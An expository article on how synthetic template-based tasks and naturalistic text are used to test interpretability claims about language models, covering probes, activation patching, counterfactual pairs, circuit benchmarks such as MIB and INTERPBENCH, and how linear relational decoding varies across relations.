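# Synthetic and naturalistic tasks as tests of interpretability claims about language models

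## Claims about internal representations and the tests behind them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work on language models, which predict the next word of a text, tries to establish claims of the form "the model represents X". X might be the number of a sentence's subject, the country that a question is about, or an unstated step on the way to an answer. Nobody can check such a claim just by looking inside the model, because its internals are a very large collection of unlabeled numbers. So researchers give the model a task and record or alter those numbers while it runs. They usually build the task themselves, from a handful of sentence patterns and a short list of names. A correct result on such a task can support much less than the researchers conclude from it.

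### Reading activations and changing them

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model completes it with "8", and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Perhaps the model identifies the animal as a spider and then retrieves the number of legs. Or perhaps "legs" and "webs" have occurred near "eight" often enough in its training text that it can answer without identifying the animal. Both accounts predict the same output, so we can't tell from the output which is right.

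The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each position. This vector, called the residual stream, works as a memory shared by the model's layers. Each layer in turn takes the current vector as input and adds the result of its own computation. Before the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it uses these scores to make its prediction. Activations are the values that these internal numbers take on a particular prompt. An internal representation is a pattern in the activations that carries a piece of information, whether or not the model uses it. If the model really identifies the spider as an intermediate step, a pattern representing the spider should appear somewhere in the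 middle layers.

Researchers can look for a representation of a property with a probe, a simple model, usually linear, trained to read the property from activations. They collect prompts, label each one (spider or no spider), record the activation vector *h* at some layer, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the spider prompts and low for the others. The weights give a direction in activation space that tracks the property. The Claude study used a simpler method: it averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same animal through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts in the set. Both methods require researchers to choose the concept and the prompts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can only find concepts that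 researchers were already looking for and could define well enough to label.

A causal intervention changes activations during a run to test whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For the spider prompt, the researchers already had a vector for each word in the vocabulary, computed from the average effect of an activation on the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later. They measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest alone. If *h* is the original activation, *V* holds the two vectors, *V*⁺ is its pseudoinverse, *c = V*⁺*h* gives the two amounts and *σ* swaps them, then the new activation is *h + V(σ(c) − c)*. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage to a model lowers accuracy, whereas the hypothesis predicted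 this specific wrong answer.

Another common intervention, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the two prompts have the answers "Paris" and "Rome", patching shows which parts of the model carry the difference between them. Sharkey and colleagues note that it does not show what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. The choice of prompts therefore limits what patching can find. Researchers often use patching to search for a circuit, a set of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour.

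### Four claims of rising strength

"The model represents the spider" could mean at least four things:

1. The information can be decoded from the activations.
2. The model uses it to answer the items in the test.
3. The model uses the same representation across relations, a relation being a mapping from one thing to another, such as animal to number of legs or country to capital.
4. The model uses it when processing ordinary text.

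To show that information is decodable, a probe must at least do well on examples it wasn't trained on, because activation vectors are long enough that a probe can easily fit accidental correlations. But even an excellent probe doesn't show whether anything downstream depends on the pattern it found. In the Claude study, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and set it several tasks, and the word "Spanish" appeared in their readout of the activations in all of them. They then swapped the Spanish vector for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The model needs information about the language to continue in it, but it seems to get that information from somewhere other than the representation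 the researchers could read.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to interpretability claims. The ladder ranks statements about association, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in a single given case, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. Probe accuracy, however high, is evidence of association, so it cannot establish that a model computes with a concept, which is a claim about the effects of interventions.

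Showing that a model uses a representation on the tested items therefore requires an intervention with a predicted effect, such as the spider swap, which worked in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model, over a set of 50 such questions. Even then, changing a component may shift the output even if the component isn't necessary, because other pathways may do the same job. The result is also usually an average, and Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a circuit approximated a model's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on individual examples poorly.

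Some philosophers would speak of representation only when a system uses the information. Harding's criteria, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports them, require the system to use it to perform a given task. The verdict is then always relative to that task, and the paper objects that this loses a good deal of generality. Relying on one task also creates a practical problem. Suppose every item in a test asks for a number of legs. The results would then be the same whether a vector means "spider" or "eight-legged", so a successful swap can't show which it means. Adding items that ask for the animal's name in Spanish would distinguish the two. Joshi and colleagues describe the general problem: if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately from that data.

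To support a claim of reuse across relations, the same representation, unchanged, must have the right effect in questions about different relations. In the Claude study, researchers replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave China's answer to each. A larger experiment covered four kinds of thing (countries, months, animals and number words) with four relations for each, for a total of 192 swaps. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small integers by some other route, or that their vectors for number words may not match the ones it uses. Testing only countries would have made the results look much better.

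Even a representation that works for every relation tried may play little part in ordinary text. The test prompts are short and stop where the answer belongs. An article about spiders may already contain the word "spider", so the model doesn't have to infer it, and may also give the number of legs, which the model could copy. To support the claim, researchers would have to produce the predicted effect on text that wasn't written with the hypothesis in mind, and show how often the representation matters there. They have reason not to assume the effect will carry over, since Joshi and colleagues list model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt and probes that fail when the data changes.

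Showing that a model uses information, and not just that the information can be decoded, takes a new kind of experiment. Each stronger claim after that requires repeating that kind of experiment on different material, so the choice of task matters a great deal. It is easy to write the stronger claim without running the extra experiment. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. But one recurring pattern was to state a result from a single distribution of prompts as if it held more widely.

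### Corpus sentences and templates

A template is a fixed sentence with slots that a program fills, such as "The capital of [country] is". Filling the slot from a list of countries gives a synthetic task, a test whose items are generated by rule, so that the correct answer and the intended intermediate steps are known. A naturalistic evaluation uses text or requests that were not generated to fit the hypothesis. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, for example, Trott (2025) measured how strongly components of several small models attend to the preceding token, using ten English stories of about a thousand words each. A relation family is a group of relations over the same kind of entity or of the same semantic type. For example, capital, language and continent are all relations about countries. Papers count families differently. The 192 swaps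 above cover sixteen relations, but only four families when grouped by kind of entity.

The choice between natural and generated sentences predates current models. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a recurrent network, the dominant design at the time, could learn that English verbs agree with their subjects. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each off before a present-tense verb ("The keys to the cabinet…"), and trained the network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but most natural sentences are easy, and even a network given only the nouns was wrong in less than 5%. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in the example, the full network's error rate rose to around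 6%, and with four such distracting nouns it reached 17.6%.

That is still an impressive score on the hard cases, but Linzen and colleagues needed an enormous test set to find enough of them. To study the network's activations, they used constructed sentence openings instead of Wikipedia text. They wrote 80 openings on the patterns "The toy(s) of the boy(s)" and "The toy(s) that the boy(s)", which differ in one word that determines which noun the next verb agrees with. With everything else held constant, they could see one unit track the number of the first noun, reset at "that", and switch to the number of the second.

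Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built their test entirely from templates. They argued that hard constructions are rare in corpora, that automatic parsers make more mistakes on them, and that naturally occurring sentences contain confounds. Their templates produced about 350,000 pairs such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", and a model passed an item if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They conceded that the sentences were "somewhat artificial" but considered this partly an advantage, because it removed clues that meaning and familiar word combinations would provide. BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, extended the approach to 67 types of contrast with 1,000 generated pairs each, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Some later collections have returned to corpora. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025),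 for example, derives its pairs from parsed sentences in many languages.

Templates do not remove every unwanted influence on a model's score, which still depends partly on the words that fill the slots. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) recounts that Marvin and Linzen themselves noticed that recurrent networks conjugated "be" correctly more often than "swim".

Circuit research later adopted the same kind of material, for instance in the well-known study of how a model completes a sentence with the name of the indirect object. Patching requires pairs of prompts that differ in one controlled respect, and a template can generate as many as researchers need. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers usually begin by choosing a task that the model can do and a dataset for it. They call the result "streetlight interpretability" because researchers have picked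 tasks that are simple to define and study. This makes the method look easier to apply than it is, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

### Dimensions of naturalness

Naturalness has several dimensions, and a test can score high on one and low on another, so tests can't be divided simply into synthetic and natural.

One difference between synthetic and naturalistic tasks is who wrote the text. Wikipedia's contributors did not write their sentences to test recurrent networks. A program fills in a template without checking whether the result sounds odd. Researchers who write items by hand fall somewhere in between. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) used handwritten items because (semi-)automatic generation can produce sentences that make no sense. These items were meant to sound as natural as possible, but they were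 still written for the experiment.

The variety of a test's wording is separate from which relations it covers and how often each occurs. A language model can rephrase one question about capitals in a thousand ways, which varies the wording but still tests a single relation. A test could also cover fifty relations with one rigid template for each. The Wikipedia test used sentences by real authors with varied wording, but they were all used to test subject-verb agreement, and Linzen and colleagues left it to further research whether the results would extend to other constructions.

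Finally, the tasks differ in how they arise in real use. People do ask language models about animals and capitals, but seldom by giving them a sentence with the last word missing. Almost nobody asks whether the next verb will be singular or plural, although a model constantly has to produce the correct form when it writes.

Calling a test "naturalistic" is uninformative unless readers know in which of these respects it is naturalistic. Calling it "synthetic" doesn't settle whether it is a good test either, as the 80 openings about toys and boys show. A task's value depends on which of the four claims it can support.

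## How a synthetic task is built and what each choice fixes

The designer of a synthetic task has to decide what its items are about, what to compare each item with, which answers to allow, which items to keep and how to score the result. Each decision makes the experiment easier to run or interpret, but also limits the conclusions it can support. These limits are easy to miss because most of the decisions seem routine.

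### Relations, entities and templates

Researchers need relations with a single short answer that the model already knows, such as a country's capital or language. The cause of a war is unsuitable because people dispute it and need more than a word to state it. Known answers make items easy to mark, but a finding about "relational knowledge" then covers only knowledge that fits into a word or two.

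*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context harms models' answers, chooses its relations more carefully than most studies do. It takes them from LRE, an existing collection, and covers three groups that circuit research had treated separately: facts about an entity (a country's capital, the instrument a person plays), categories (the class an object belongs to) and location (the country a city or landmark is in). Its qualitative conclusions hold for each relation individually, so they can't be the product of one unusual relation. However, four of the six relations it gives as examples concern places.

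The list of entities raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the names are famous, the model has probably learned the fact, but the result doesn't show what it does with obscure names. Holding some entities back for the test helps a little. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has a private test set for one task, with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. A method that works only on the public names would fail on this set. But the private sentences still describe one person giving something to another, so success on them is not evidence about other behaviours.

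Using several templates guards against findings that depend on one wording. Mueller and colleagues phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways and use 43 templates and 166 names for the sentences about giving. However, the extra wordings don't add new relations to the task.

### Counterfactual pairs

Each item then gets a counterfactual prompt, which differs from it in one variable and supplies the activations for patching. Copying activations from this prompt gives the model values that it produces by itself, which adding noise or setting activations to zero might not do. If the answer changes, the variable that differs must be responsible.

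The drawback is that the choice of twin determines what the experiment tests. In indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in the field, the right answer is "Mary" for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Suppose the twin changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts then differ in which name occurs twice, and patching will pick out components that track the repetition.

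Now suppose the twin instead replaces Mary with Anna. "John" occurs twice in both prompts, so a component that detects the repetition does much the same in both runs, and copying its activations changes little. The experiment would find the components that carry the name "Mary" to the answer but could miss the repetition step. Mueller and colleagues make the same point: a random name in the twin changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random one. They therefore fix the twins of every item in advance, eight for each IOI sentence. A researcher who has used only one kind of twin can claim only to have found the components behind that contrast, not how the model does IOI.

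### Allowed answers, discarded items and the score

Researchers commonly restrict answers to a single token so that they can read the result from one position after one run of the model, without having to generate text and judge whether it is correct. Mueller and colleagues require every name in the IOI task to be a single token for all the models they test. This favours common names, since tokenizers tend to split rare ones. The single-token restriction also excludes answers that the model builds over several steps, where the first word affects the rest, although most of what people ask language models for requires such answers.

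Researchers also tend to discard items that the model gets wrong, because those items can't show how it produces a correct answer. In the benchmark's tests, GPT-2 Small got 92% of IOI items right but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the additions, so there is little to explain outside IOI. But filtering limits the finding to items the model gets right. It can also make comparisons between models misleading. Llama 3.1 8B solved 95% of the additions and Qwen 2.5 0.5B solved 30%, so after filtering, any circuits found in the two models would describe different sets of sums.

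A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model recalled the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined items that GPT-2 XL gets right in CounterFact, a widely used set of factual statements. The model might have relied on a shortcut for 510 of them. The wording of the prompt favoured the answer by itself in 335 cases, a name did in 155, and both did in 20. The study also examined 816 items about subjects popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact. It found signs of a shortcut in 338 of these, which leaves about 478 candidates for genuine recall. Some items in either group may be lucky guesses, because the study's test for guessing didn't work on this dataset. A circuit averaged over all the correct items would mix at least two ways of answering.

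The last choice is the score. Mueller and colleagues use *m*, the model's score for the item's correct answer minus its score for the twin's answer. To test a circuit *C*, they leave its components alone and set every other component of the full model *N* to the value it takes on the twin. The circuit's faithfulness is *f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))*, where ∅ is the "empty circuit", in which every component has its value from the twin. If *m* is 4 for the intact model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit being tested, then *f* = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

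They found that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes, so they split it into two scores. Both scores follow *f* over circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards finding components that help the model answer correctly. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards matching the model's behaviour, including components that work against the right answer. A circuit with *f* = 1.3, perhaps because it omits some of the components that work against the right answer, improves the first score and worsens the second. Reporting only one score can support a claim about which components help or about what the model does, but not both. Since *m* compares only two tokens, a circuit can also score perfectly when the model gives a third token a higher probability than either.

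### A task with sixteen prompts

To see how the restrictions combine, take four cities and ask for the capital and the language of the country each is in.

| City | Country (unstated) | Capital | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | France | Paris | French |
| Milan | Italy | Rome | Italian |
| Osaka | Japan | Tokyo | Japanese |
| Munich | Germany | Berlin | German |

One template is "The capital of the country that includes Milan is" and the other is "Milan is in a country whose capital is". Replacing "capital" with "language" gives the prompts for the other relation, so four cities make sixteen prompts. The hypothesis is that the model works out the country and uses the same representation of it for both questions. To test this, we copy the activation at the city's name from a Milan prompt into the matching Lyon prompt. The model should then answer "Rome" to the capital question and "Italian"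 to the language question. Each prompt has three counterparts that differ only in the city, which gives 48 swaps, and we will suppose that all of them work.

This would be a good result by the usual standards, with a specific wrong answer predicted in advance, two relations and two wordings. At least these explanations would remain:

- The copied activation represents Milan, and later layers go from Milan straight to Rome without any representation of Italy. A question about the city itself, such as which river it lies on, would help here, since replacing only the country should leave that answer alone.
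- It represents "Italian-speaking". Every country in the table has its own language, so the language identifies the capital just as well as the country does. Adding Vienna would help, because it shares a language with Munich but not a capital.
- It already contains the answer. In the first template the model has read "capital" by the time it reaches "Milan", so "Rome" may be sitting in the activation. In the second template the question comes later, but the activation could still hold "Rome" and "Italian" side by side as separate facts.
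- The model works out the country only because both templates contain the word "country". It might not do so when it meets Milan in an article.
- The four cities are large and much written about, and the model handles less familiar ones in some other way.

Running more swaps of the same kind, even 48,000 of them, would not remove any of these. One could test part of the third with the existing prompts by copying from a language question into a capital question. The model should answer "Rome" if what is copied is the country, and "Italian" if it is a ready-made answer. But the prompts in such a pair differ in both city and relation, so a researcher who used only twins that differ in one variable would not run this test. Both relations also concern countries, so the task contains only one relation family when relations are grouped by kind of entity, which limits the conclusion statistically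 as well.

### The case for synthetic control

Most of these rival explanations would also apply to natural text, along with new ones, so they are not a reason to prefer it. In the synthetic task, adding a specific city would separate country from language, whereas trying to find two newspaper articles that differ only in that respect would be hopeless.

The strongest reason to build a task is that the builder knows the intermediate variable. If intervening on the country has no effect in an article, the hypothesis might be false, or the model might have copied "Rome" from an earlier paragraph. In the sixteen prompts, the model can't copy the capital, and the hypothesis predicts exactly which wrong answer should follow the swap, so a failure to produce that answer counts against the hypothesis.

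Natural text makes it just as hard to control for memorised facts. In associative recall, the prompt lists pairs and then repeats one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", and the model must answer "3". The pairing holds only in this prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training. Mueller and colleagues include multiple-choice questions on the same principle ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), which test whether the model can handle the format when it needs no outside knowledge. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on invented facts. Some abilities also seldom occur in isolation in ordinary text, which Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, give as a reason for studying combinations of relations with generated data.

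A closed set of prompts even permits something like proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or returns a counterexample, to check whether a circuit makes the same decision as a symbolic program on every prompt in a specified set. In a model the size of GPT-2, the study verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on a set of 1,280 prompts. A sample of natural text could not support a claim about every case. However, the result covers only those 1,280 prompts. It also applies to an altered model, because the study first removed the network's normalisation steps and replaced some attention heads (the components that move information between positions) with programs.

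### Similar accuracy by different mechanisms

Associative recall also shows why even a well-controlled task needs interventions. People have treated it as a test of "induction", in which the model stores each key with its value as it reads and looks up the pair when the key appears again. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) checked whether models that pass the test actually work this way. They trained small networks of several designs from scratch, with 32 pairs in each prompt. Standard attention, the mechanism in most current language models, reached 100% accuracy. Based and Mamba, two designs meant to need less computation on long texts, reached 99.06% and 91.25%.

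The researchers corrupted the relevant key in the prompt, which made the networks fail, and then restored the original activation at one place at a time. They measured the share of the lost probability that came back: *(p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(original) − p(corrupted))*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer. If a network uses induction, the position of the value should also carry information about its key by the second layer, so restoring that position should repair the answer. Doing so brought back all of the lost probability in nearly every trained attention network, and Based behaved the same way. In Mamba, the position of the final query mattered instead, because Mamba retrieves the value directly at the end without storing the pairs along the way.

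Each value in the original task stands right next to its key, which might make the task too easy, so Arora and colleagues built a harder version, Associative Treecall. A random grammar generates its text, and related symbols can be some distance apart. The same split appeared. In one setting Mamba beat attention, 92.19% to 80.94%, while still using direct retrieval. When 20% of the query–answer pairs were held out of training, all designs did worse, but Mamba still generalised to some extent by the same mechanism, so it was not just memorising.

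The researchers needed a synthetic task to expose this difference between the designs, because they had to know which token to corrupt and where a stored pair should appear. The networks were small and trained only on the task, and Arora and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the comparison to real-world models.

### Models with a circuit known in advance

Interventions can give misleading results too, and researchers don't know the true circuit of an ordinary model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that no established method produces unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers, the type of network behind most language models. To check a method, researchers therefore build models whose circuits they already know.

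*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The user writes the program in RASP, a language whose operations resemble what a transformer can do. Researchers can then run an interpretability tool on the transformer and compare the tool's explanation with the program. However, compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and a method might do well on them by exploiting this. They also have no features in superposition, meaning that no features share dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they often have more layers than they need and much larger internal vectors than usual.

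Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train new networks to do what the compiled ones do. They first assign each component of the known circuit to a component of the new network. During training they pick two inputs, copy one component's value from the second input's run into the first, in both the known circuit and the network, and penalise any difference between the two outputs. Components outside the circuit could still do part of the computation, so they also swap the values of those components and penalise any change in the output. They produce 86 small transformers whose weights resemble those of ordinarily trained ones. For 85 of them the circuit comes from a compiled program, and for the other it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit that earlier research had proposed for GPT-2.

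In earlier work, ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on connections, had seemed about as good as subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). But the networks' unusual training may have contributed to this result. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. They also found that setting components outside the circuit to zero had an effect. The circuits may not be quite as specified, or setting values to zero may be an unreliable test, as many researchers believe.

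They describe the collection as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find the right circuit here won't find it in a state-of-the-art language model. That seems plausible for most methods, though the gradient problem suggests that a method could fail here for reasons peculiar to these networks. Success is less likely to carry over than failure, because each network runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

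Known circuits validate the method, but they can't show that a given circuit exists in a deployed model. The IOI network, for example, implements the proposed circuit because its makers trained it to. It demonstrates that a transformer can work that way, but GPT-2 may still do something else. Known circuits can also test explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 such circuits, gives an AI agent the circuit, and checks whether the agent can work out what each component does.

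### Two benchmarks compared

MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, applies most of the steps above on a large scale, mainly in ordinary trained models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for locating a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, within the activations. The main tasks are these:

| Task | Items | What varies |
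|---|---|---|
| IOI | 40,000 | names, objects and 43 templates |
| Arithmetic | about 75,000 | numbers, addition or subtraction, and six templates |
| Multiple choice | 260 | objects and their colours |
| ARC | about 7,500 | grade-school science questions |

The track for variables also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts about named entities whose attributes researchers can vary independently. Mueller and colleagues picked IOI and arithmetic because many others had studied them, and multiple choice and ARC because they had been studied little or not at all, so that methods could not succeed just by being tuned to familiar tasks.

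The benchmark covers fewer relations than its item counts suggest. IOI involves no factual relation, arithmetic has two operations, and the multiple-choice questions all ask for an object's colour. ARC is the most natural of the four tasks because its questions come from an existing test of scientific knowledge. But its twins include questions with the answer letters changed or the options reordered. Both questions in such a pair test the same science, so an intervention on the pair can show how the model gets from an option to its letter, but not how it knows the science.

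Distributed alignment search did best among the methods for locating variables. It uses examples labelled with the variable to find the part of activation space that carries it. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without such labels, did no better than individual neurons. This result is useful to anyone who already knows which variable to look for. It is weaker evidence about finding variables nobody has defined, because distributed alignment search learned from the same kind of pairs that the benchmark scored it on. Knowing the intended steps also doesn't mean that the model takes them. Mueller and colleagues did not clearly find the carried 1 that is used in addition as taught at school.

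Ni and colleagues' benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall, has far more relations. The model must look up a pair in the prompt and recall a fact, as in "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". A program picks two of seven relational schemas, chooses a relation from each, samples matching entities and distractors, and fills templates with them. Four schemas are common sense (people's genders, kinds of things, uses of things, and adjectives with their synonyms and antonyms) and three are factual (people's occupations, the countries of cities, and the countries of landmarks). The program can also negate the statement, turn it into a yes-or-no question, or reorder its parts.

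These options multiply to 384 tasks with 4,608 examples. That count is a poor guide to variety, though, because all the tasks come from the same seven schemas, which fall into four families by kind of entity: people, things, adjectives and places. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, averaged 71.5%. Every model scored below 40% when it had to combine two relations and handle a negation. Ni and colleagues take results like these as evidence that the models have a fundamental deficiency in combining relations.

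To find the mechanism, they traced circuits in Vicuna-33B, an open model, on eight of the 384 tasks. Several attention heads recurred across tasks, including some that seem to signal that a statement is true and others that it is false. But the model used different heads to produce the final word in negated and affirmative sentences, so one circuit would not have covered both, even within the benchmark. Vicuna-33B solves all eight tasks with high accuracy, so they can show how it combines relations when it succeeds, but they leave the failures that motivated the benchmark unexplained.

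## How much findings differ from one relation to another

Testing a claim on two or three relations may not be enough, because language models do not seem to handle all relations in the same way. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied a single method to 47 relations, and the relations' scores ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. The spread is equally wide for a newer model on the same data.

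### One affine map per relation

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add facts about Miles Davis to the activation at his name, and later layers retrieve "trumpet" from that activation. The retrieval involves many attention heads and non-linear functions. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a much simpler function, an affine map, could approximate it. An affine map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

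Let *s* be the activation at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and *o* the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the first token of the object. For each relation *r*, the approximation is

*o ≈ LRE(s) = βWᵣs + bᵣ*

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. To find *Wᵣ*, the researchers take eight example subjects and compute the Jacobian for each, a matrix that gives how much every number in *o* changes when a number in *s* changes slightly. *Wᵣ* is the average of the eight matrices, and *bᵣ* is the average of what remains, *o − Wᵣs*. The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow, so the constant *β* makes them steeper. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they set it to 2.25.

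They then apply the map to new subjects and measure faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. To measure a second score, causality, they run the map backwards to find the change in *s* that should turn the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", make that change, and count how often the model gives the new answer. Both scores cover only facts that the model gets right.

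The dataset has 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense ones (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic ones and 7 that capture biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues report robust maps for 48% of the relations, which corresponds to a cut-off of about 60% faithfulness. Of the 46 relations in their table for GPT-J, 31 score at least 0.50, 22 at least 0.60 and 12 at least 0.80. The scores are spread across the range, so there is no clear line between relations that have robust maps and relations that don't.

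The kind of entity a relation is about doesn't predict its score very well. The next table compares some of the GPT-J results with those that Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, obtained from the same dataset with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B.

| Subject | Relation | GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |
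| Country | capital | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Country | language | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Country | currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Person | professional sport | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Person | native language | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Person | occupation | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Person | mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person | father | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company | headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Company | CEO | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In both models, currencies don't show the strong results found for capitals, largest cities and languages, though someone who had tested only those three would probably expect them to. Results vary even more across relations about people.

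Adding templates would not have revealed these differences between relations. Hernandez and colleagues tried four wordings of the capital question, and faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. With three wordings of the occupation question, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.46. Rewording a relation changed faithfulness by at most 0.05, but switching to another relation about the same kind of subject could change it by more than 0.6.

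The ranking of relations is fairly stable across the older models. GPT-J's ranking correlates at 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and at 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's, although the correlation between those two is lower, at 0.58. The score for a single relation can differ a lot between models. For the country a landmark is in, GPT-J scores 0.36 and OLMo-3-7B scores 0.80. Some of that gap may come from differences in procedure, since Rohweder and colleagues chose *β* separately for each relation and did not limit the test to correct answers.

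The interventions worked more often than the readouts, with an average causality of 0.81 on GPT-J. For the country a city is in, faithfulness was 0.44 but causality was 0.89, so a map can be too crude to reproduce the model's answers and still be useful for changing them. Causality also varied, from 0.25 for the evolutions of Pokémon to 1.00 for the gender associated with an occupation. Results for one relation are therefore not a safe guide to the others, even when they come from an intervention instead of the probe-like score.

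GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies, yet none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers. They take this as a sign that the model retrieves CEOs in a more complicated, non-linear way. The relations with the lowest scores have names of people or companies as answers, and they suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer. That seems plausible, but the methods all built their linear maps from very few examples, so a low score could also mean that they failed to find a linear map that exists.

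### Word forms and whole sentences

Word forms gave much better results. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested GPT-J on 38 relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs such as "society" and "societies", and compared the full affine map with the matrix alone, without *bᵣ*. On 14 morphological relations, the full map reached 95% faithfulness and the matrix alone 90%. On the other relations, which concern world facts and word meanings, the full map reached 61% and the matrix alone 40%. Someone who tested only plurals and verb endings could have concluded that a single matrix is enough to describe how the model handles relations.

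Even similar scores can come from different operations. Xia and Kalita tested Llama-7B in several languages, and the affine map scored 68% on plurals and 70% on the colours of things. But the matrix alone scored 56% on plurals and only 19% on colours, while adding a constant vector without the matrix scored 45% on colours. The affine map's scores alone would not have shown this difference.

Part of the success on morphology may come from copying the stem. Xia and Kalita checked the matrix's top predictions at one layer. For plurals, the top prediction was the correct form 42 times and never the bare stem. For nouns in "-ness", it was the correct form 7 times and the bare stem 35 times. If the tokenizer splits "righteousness" after "righteous", a map that repeats the adjective would count as faithful. Xia and Kalita ran no interventions, so their results concern what a linear map can reproduce,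 not what the model uses.

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied whole sentences instead of names and words. Their four relations link a sentence to its language, its tense, whether it is subjective, and whether it is true. They recorded the activation *s* after the model had read the sentence alone, then trained a linear probe to reproduce the probabilities the model gives when it also receives the question. For each possible answer *y*, the probe computes *w_y·s + b_y* and converts the results into probabilities. They trained it on thousands of sentences and kept 20% of each dataset for testing.

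On Llama-3.1 8B, the probe matched the model's own answers well for all four relations. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lowest for subjectivity, at 0.88, and reached 0.98 for language. On Gemma-2 2B, tense and truthfulness again scored about 0.90 or higher, but language dropped to 0.62 and subjectivity to 0.50. A researcher testing these four relations would therefore report that linearity is general if they used only Llama, but that it depends on the relation if they used only Gemma.

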